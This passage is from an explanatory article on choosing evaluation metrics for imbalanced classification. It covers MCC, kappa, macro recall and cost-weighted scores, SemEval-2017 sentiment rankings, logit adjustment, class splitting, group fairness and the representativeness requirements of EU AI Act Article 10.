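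For choosing a judge, however, the dependence on q is justified, because q(1 − q) is the variance of the judge's label and so measures the noise that J leaves out. If two models have similar violation rates, the judge with the highest MCC at those rates needs the fewest responses to tell them apart. This explains the results above, since Judges A and B have almost the same MCC at 8.3% violations (0.427 and 0.423), while Judge D has a higher MCC than Judge C at 20% (0.41 and 0.35). MCC is useful here only if the developer calculates it for the violation rates of the models being compared, even if the labelled set has a different rate.

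*Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement between two people who label the same items, has a similar form:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the accuracy the judge would have if it assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it does now. Kappa is 0.38 for Judge A and 0.42 for Judge B, so it reverses J's ranking of the two judges. Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, which is the wrong thing to measure when the true labels are known, and that it can fall towards zero when a class is rare.

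Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used it instead of F1, arguing that it handles unequal classes well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because its classes were unequal. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites Collot and colleagues but recommends kappa, or a related measure, as the main figure for a judge's reliability.

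Some of the standard justifications for choosing a score have little support. For example, papers often repeat that MCC is "generally regarded as a balanced measure", but *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traced the phrase to a 2007 Wikipedia edit and found no evidence for it there.

### The SemEval-2017 sentiment contest

The choice of score can also decide who wins a public contest. One 2017 task in SemEval, an annual series of contests for language-processing programs, was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The English test set had 12,284 tweets, of which 48% were neutral, 32% negative and 19% positive.

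*SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) ranked systems by macro recall, preferring it to accuracy because it is less sensitive to the class mix. Earlier editions had used the average F1 of the positive and negative classes, leaving out neutral. The systems DataStories and BB_twtr shared first place.

Opitz recalculated the results with other scores. The table shows the two winners, the third-placed system and the one in fifth place.

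| System | Recall, negative | Recall, neutral | Recall, positive | Macro recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DataStories | 82.9% | 51.2% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 65.1% | 0.654 | 0.480 |
| BB_twtr | 87.8% | 51.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 0.660 | 0.492 |
| LIA | 81.7% | 56.0% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 0.660 | 0.481 |
| NNEMBs | 69.8% | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 66.4% | 0.660 | 0.470 |

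NNEMBs had the highest accuracy in the contest. Its recalls were also much more even than the winners', with a gap of 6 points between its best and worst class, compared with 36 for BB_twtr. The eighth-placed system's recalls were even closer together but lower on average. Opitz suggests that someone who doesn't know what mix of tweets to expect might prefer NNEMBs.

Whether that is right depends on how the class mix may vary. NNEMBs is better on neutral tweets and BB_twtr on negative ones. If the ratio of negative to positive tweets stays as in the test, NNEMBs has higher accuracy whenever more than about 46% of tweets are neutral. With the class mix of the contest's training data, which had far fewer negative tweets, NNEMBs's accuracy lead would grow from 0.6 points to about 3.5. With equal classes, BB_twtr would lead by 1.3 points.

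A user who wants to avoid very low recall for any class can score classifiers by the geometric or harmonic mean of the recalls instead of the ordinary average, as Opitz proposes. Both give more weight to low values. By the harmonic mean, NNEMBs ranks first of the four with 66.8%, and BB_twtr ranks last with 65.0%.

The accuracy differences among the top systems could be due to chance. The 0.6-point gap between NNEMBs and BB_twtr would have a standard error of about 0.6 points if the two systems' errors were unrelated. Recall for individual classes differs by much more than sampling error, so it is a better basis for choosing.

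Official rank may affect how much attention a system gets. When Opitz counted citations, DataStories had 555 and BB_twtr 271, while none of the other six systems in the top eight had more than 30.

The 2017 organizers explained their choice of score, but many others have not. Opitz examined 42 papers that described SemEval classification contests from a five-year period and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for the metric. About 11% gave a sensible argument for using it, and 14.3% gave a weak one, such as that the classes were unequal in size. The other 73.8% gave no argument or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Macro F1 was the most common choice, and it was sometimes unclear which of its two formulas the organizers had used.

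Opitz recommends that organizers state the formula, explain how the score relates to the class mix they expect in use, and report more than one score. If they cannot make a strong case for a single score, they can name several winners.

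## Should every class count equally?

Combining several classes into one score requires giving each class a weight, and test data can't show what the weights should be. They depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does and to whom, which is a value judgement. A team that picks accuracy or macro recall is also picking a set of weights, even if nobody discusses them.

### Class weights as costs

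The natural test set has 9,000 routine messages, 900 complaints and 100 threats. Every mistake lowers accuracy by 1/10,000. Each class makes up a third of macro recall, divided equally among its messages, so one missed threat lowers macro recall by 1/300, one mislabelled complaint by 1/2,700 and one mislabelled routine message by 1/27,000. A missed threat therefore lowers it as much as 90 mislabelled routine messages.

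Opitz explains the same weighting as a series of bets. The classifier stakes one coin on each label, and a correct label pays 1 divided by the prevalence of the class. That is 1.11 coins for a routine message, 11.1 for a complaint and 100 for a threat. On the natural set, the message classifier would stake 10,000 coins and get back 21,000. A program that labelled everything "routine" would break even.

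The figure of 90 comes only from the class mix, and Smits objected to Youden's J for the same reason. If threats fell to 0.1% of messages and routine messages stayed at 90%, the figure would rise to 900.

Accuracy gives every message equal weight, which makes sense when all mistakes do about the same harm. If a wrong label only sends a message to the wrong desk, where someone forwards it, the best classifier is the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

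Weighting every class equally makes more sense when nobody knows how common each class will be in use, or when researchers compare methods with no particular use in mind. In *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020) link their field's balanced test sets to the goal of performing equally well on all classes. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) call the ordinary error rate unsuitable for skewed data because a program can achieve a low error rate by always predicting the most common class. That is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but it does not show that equal class weights are right.

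A team can also state its costs and calculate the score from them:

weighted score = sum of (cost × prevalence × recall) ÷ sum of (cost × prevalence)

Weighting every example equally gives accuracy, and weighting each example by 1 ÷ the prevalence of its class gives macro recall. Suppose the team decides that mislabelling a complaint is 3 times as bad as mislabelling a routine message, and that missing a threat is 20 times as bad. The table shows each class's resulting share of the total weight.

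| Weights | Routine | Complaint | Threat | Score of the message classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal per message (accuracy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 94.3% |
| Stated costs of 1, 3 and 20 | 66% | 20% | 15% | 84.0% |
| Equal per class (macro recall) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 70.0% |

It helps to state how bad each kind of mistake is, because readers can then challenge the figures, but they may not agree on them. A rough range is often enough, as in the choice between Judges A and B. The second message classifier described earlier makes 70 fewer mistakes on threats than the first and 90 more on routine messages, so it is the better choice if a missed threat is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a mislabelled routine message. Few people would dispute that it is, yet accuracy favours the first classifier.

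Macro recall can also go wrong in the other direction. A change to the classifier might catch one more threat but also mislabel 80 more routine messages as threats. Macro recall would rise slightly, because there are 90 routine messages for every threat, but precision for threats would fall from 23% to 15%. A team that considers a missed threat 20 times as bad as a false alarm would reject the change.

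The harm from an error can also depend on which wrong label a message gets. If the classifier labels a threat "complaint", the person who handles complaints will probably notice the threat, but if it labels the threat "routine", the message may go unread for days. Accuracy and macro recall don't measure this difference. A table with a separate penalty for each pair of true class and assigned label can include it.

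### Two decision rules

The choice of weights also affects how a classifier should behave. Suppose it estimates a probability p for each class before choosing a label. The best choice depends on the score:

- For accuracy, choose the class with the highest p.
- For macro recall, choose the class with the highest p ÷ prevalence.
- For stated costs, choose the class with the highest p × cost.

A correct label raises macro recall by an amount proportional to 1 ÷ the class's prevalence. The expected gain from choosing a class is therefore proportional to p ÷ prevalence, which gives the second rule.

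Take a message with a 95% probability of being routine and a 5% probability of being a threat:

| | Routine | Threat | Best label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.05 | Routine |
| Prevalence | 0.90 | 0.01 | |
| Probability ÷ prevalence | 1.06 | 5.00 | Threat |

If the natural test set contained 100 messages like this, about 95 would be routine and 5 would be threats. Labeling all 100 "threat" instead of "routine" would lower accuracy by 0.9 points and raise macro recall by about 1.3 points. Each message can have only one label, so no rule can maximize both scores.

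If we specify how bad each error is, the best label for this message is "threat" when missing a threat is more than 19 times as bad as mislabelling a routine message (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A ratio of 20 is just enough, but 10 is not.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, dividing by prevalence is equivalent to moving the threshold. If a message can only be routine or a threat, the probability threshold for labeling it a threat is 50% for accuracy, 4.8% for a cost ratio of 20 and 1.1% for macro recall. The paper defines the prevalence ratio and the cost ratio separately, but under macro recall the cost ratio always exactly offsets the prevalence ratio.

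Menon and colleagues call their version of the second rule *logit adjustment*. Logits are the raw scores that a neural network converts into probabilities. Because they are on a logarithmic scale, dividing a probability by the prevalence is the same as subtracting the logarithm of the prevalence from the logit. This raises the threat score by 4.6 and the routine score by 0.1. Developers can make the adjustment after training or build it into the training. Balanced Softmax builds it in, which is why it did worse than ordinary softmax on the test sets most like the training data.

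Menon and colleagues point out that a seemingly simpler alternative, counting training mistakes on rare classes more heavily, has little effect on a network that can fit all its training examples perfectly, because no mistakes remain to be weighted.

The best rule for macro recall stays the same when the class mix changes, as long as the examples within each class stay the same. The rule divides each class's probability by its prevalence, so it compares only how likely the message would be if it were a threat, a complaint or a routine message. This is useful to a team that cannot predict the future mix. However, the weight that macro recall implicitly gives to an error in each class changes with the mix, whether or not the team agrees with the new weights.

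All three rules need well-calibrated probabilities, and dividing by a small prevalence magnifies any error. If only 0.5% of the messages with an estimated threat probability of 5% were really threats, the correct ratio would be 0.5 instead of 5, and "routine" would be the better label even for macro recall. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Menon and colleagues suggest either calibrating the probabilities first or tuning the strength of the adjustment on separate data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies in the training data can be the wrong divisors when a model has not learned the probabilities accurately. It uses the model's own predictions to estimate the prevalences the model has in effect learned, and divides by those instead.

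### Splitting and merging classes

Equal class weights depend on how somebody drew up the list of classes. Suppose the company splits threats into two equally common classes, threats against staff and threats against property. The classifier still recognizes 30% of each and never confuses the two. Macro recall falls from 70% to 60%, because the average now contains two recalls of 30%:

(0.96 + 0.84 + 0.30 + 0.30) ÷ 4 = 0.60

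The classifier finds the same 30 threats as before and makes the same mistakes, but the weights have changed. Threats now make up half of the average instead of a third, and one missed threat lowers the average as much as 180 mislabelled routine messages.

Changing the list of classes changes the results. In the table, "routine split in three" assumes three routine classes with 96% recall each and no confusion among them. The last row merges complaints and threats into a single class of messages that need attention, so labelling a threat "complaint" no longer counts as a mistake.

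| List of classes | Number of classes | Macro recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threats split in two | 4 | 60.0% | 94.3% |
| Original list | 3 | 70.0% | 94.3% |
| Routine split in three | 5 | 80.4% | 94.3% |
| Complaints and threats merged | 2 | 88.8% | 94.6% |

A company could therefore raise its macro recall by 10 points by dividing its routine messages into billing, delivery and account questions. This can happen without bad faith, since companies draw up categories for many reasons unrelated to testing.

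Setting explicit weights for errors avoids the problem if the weights apply to messages rather than classes. If every missed threat has a weight of 20, the weighted score is 84.0% whether threats form one class or two. Teams that prefer macro recall should at least settle the list of classes before seeing any results, and use the same list for every classifier they compare.

### Averages that favour the weakest class

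The ordinary average allows a high recall in one class to make up for a low recall in another. Someone who finds 30% recall for threats unacceptable, however well the classifier does elsewhere, may prefer the geometric or harmonic mean, as in the sentiment contest. For K classes,

geometric mean = Kth root of the product of the recalls

harmonic mean = K ÷ sum of (1 ÷ recall)

If someone picks one message at random from each class, the chance that the classifier labels all three correctly is 0.96 × 0.84 × 0.30, or 24%. The geometric mean is the cube root of this chance, 0.62.

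The next table compares four ways to summarize the recalls. For each class, the middle columns show how many points the score gains when recall in that class rises by one point. The last column shows how many mislabelled routine messages lower the score as much as one missed threat.

| Summary | Score | Gain from routine | Gain from complaint | Gain from threat | Routine messages per missed threat |
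|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary mean (macro recall) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 288 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 922 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No limit |

The minimum, or worst-class recall, depends on only one class. As long as threats remain the class with the lowest recall, a classifier could get worse at recognizing routine messages and complaints without changing the score. Chance also affects the minimum more than it affects the other summaries.

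The geometric and harmonic means have a different weakness. If recall is zero for even one class, the geometric mean is zero and the harmonic mean is normally set to zero too, however high recall is for the other classes. On iNaturalist 2018, this could happen by chance alone.

All of these summaries still depend on the list of classes. Splitting threats into two classes with 30% recall each lowers the geometric mean to 0.52 and the harmonic mean to 0.45. The minimum stays at 0.30, but it would fall to 0.02 if the company instead separated direct threats from the veiled ones that the classifier almost always misses.

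A more practical way to protect weak classes is to set a minimum recall for each one, then choose the classifier with the lowest expected cost among those that meet every minimum. These minimums are also value judgements, but people can discuss "detect at least 80% of threats" more easily than a choice between two kinds of mean.

### Unequal recall with balanced training data

Collecting enough examples of rare classes does not even out recall across classes, as Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Classes Are Not Equal*. They trained image classifiers on the full ImageNet collection, where the 1,000 classes have similar numbers of training images and exactly 50 test images each. They then sorted the classes into three equal groups by how well a standard network, ResNet-50, recognized them.

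| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 77.8% | 100% | 16% |
| ViT-B, a newer type of network | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 83.6% | 100% | 20% |

ResNet-50 recognized every ostrich but only 16% of the pictures in the class "screen". Chance alone cannot explain this gap, because if every class had a true recall of 77.8%, the worst of 1,000 classes would typically score around 56% on 50 images. Sorting the classes by ResNet-50's own results somewhat exaggerates its gap between easy and hard classes, but ViT-B still has a gap of 26.5 points between the same groups.

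Dividing by prevalence cannot help here because all the classes are equally common, so the rules for accuracy and macro recall choose the same label. Cui and colleagues traced the problem to the features that the networks extract from images, and found no bias against hard classes in the size of the final layer's weights. Images in the hard classes vary more and resemble other classes more. The networks also mislabeled many images from other classes as belonging to hard ones, whereas a network trained on skewed data tends to overuse the labels of common classes.

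Part of the difficulty comes from the class list. The class "velvet" includes velvet bags and velvet clothes for people and pets, and Cui and colleagues note that such classes can overlap with others. An ostrich is much less likely to be mistaken for something else. Equal weights still give "velvet", a material, the same influence on the score as "ostrich", an animal.

Reweighting the training examples to favour hard classes lowered accuracy on easy ones. Training on altered copies of the images and using methods that improve the model's features raised overall accuracy and helped hard classes most. A team that gives weak classes more weight in its score therefore does not always have to accept worse results on other classes.

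### Fairness between labels and between people

Cui and colleagues call unequal recall between classes "unfairness", but note that the word usually refers to differences between people, for example by gender or race. The two problems are separate, and a test set with balanced classes may not show whether a model performs equally well for each group of people.

Suppose 80% of a company's messages come from people writing in their first language and 20% from people writing in their second, with the same split among routine messages, complaints and threats. A classifier labels 90% of the first group's messages correctly in every class, but only 40% of the second group's. Recall is then 80% for every class:

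0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 40% = 80%

The classifier fails most second-language writers, but it looks perfectly fair by every score that compares labels. Accuracy, macro recall, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum are all 80%, on both a natural test set and a balanced one. Changing the class weights would not alter the 50-point gap in recall between the two groups. To find the gap, the team has to calculate recall for each group. If it weighted the groups equally, recall would be 65% for every class.

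A classifier can also do badly on the threat class while having equal recall for both groups, for example if it finds only 30% of the threats from each. Equal recall is not enough to show that it treats the groups alike, because it might label one group's harmless messages as threats more often. The team also needs the false positive rate for each group.

Real classifiers can show similar differences within a class. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) cites an earlier analysis suggesting that, for certain classes, image classifiers' confidence may depend on where the picture was collected. It also notes that many definitions of fairness are hard to apply to image recognition, partly because the input does not include the user's group. Evaluators have to record that information separately to compare the groups.

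AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a system that records staff attendance by recognizing faces. If developers trained it mostly on pictures of white men, it would probably recognize other employees less reliably. In a system like this, each employee can be a separate class. A test set with 20 pictures of every employee would then be balanced, but if nine in ten employees were white men, nine tenths of the pictures would still show white men.

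### "Sufficiently representative" data in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this question a legal matter for *high-risk* AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's page with the amendments of July 2026, requires that, in view of the system's intended purpose, training, validation and testing data be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used.

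Article 10 gives no numerical criterion for "sufficiently representative" and does not mention class proportions, so it does not forbid a balanced test set. But two of the Act's definitions limit what such a set can do alone. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance, and it includes the context and conditions of use in the system's intended purpose.

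A hiring tool that selects 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones would have a precision of 89% on a balanced set, but only 30% if 5% of real applicants were suitable. A provider that reported only the 89% would hardly have confirmed the performance that employers should expect. A balanced set could still be useful if it contained typical applicants and the provider reweighted the results to the real proportions. Article 10 also allows providers to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, so they could use a balanced set together with a natural one. This is an unofficial reading of the text.

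The AESIA guide lists "balance" (an even distribution of examples over categories) and "representativeness" (how well a sample reflects the target population) as different qualities of data. It accepts stratified sampling, which draws examples from each subgroup separately, as a way to represent every subset adequately. AESIA says there is no single answer for all cases on whether to correct an imbalance.

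A test set with balanced classes may still not represent the people and places the system is meant for. Article 10 requires data sets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A hiring tool meant for use across Europe could fail this requirement if all its test applicants came from one country, even if equal numbers were suitable and unsuitable. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find.

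These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the hiring tool. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.
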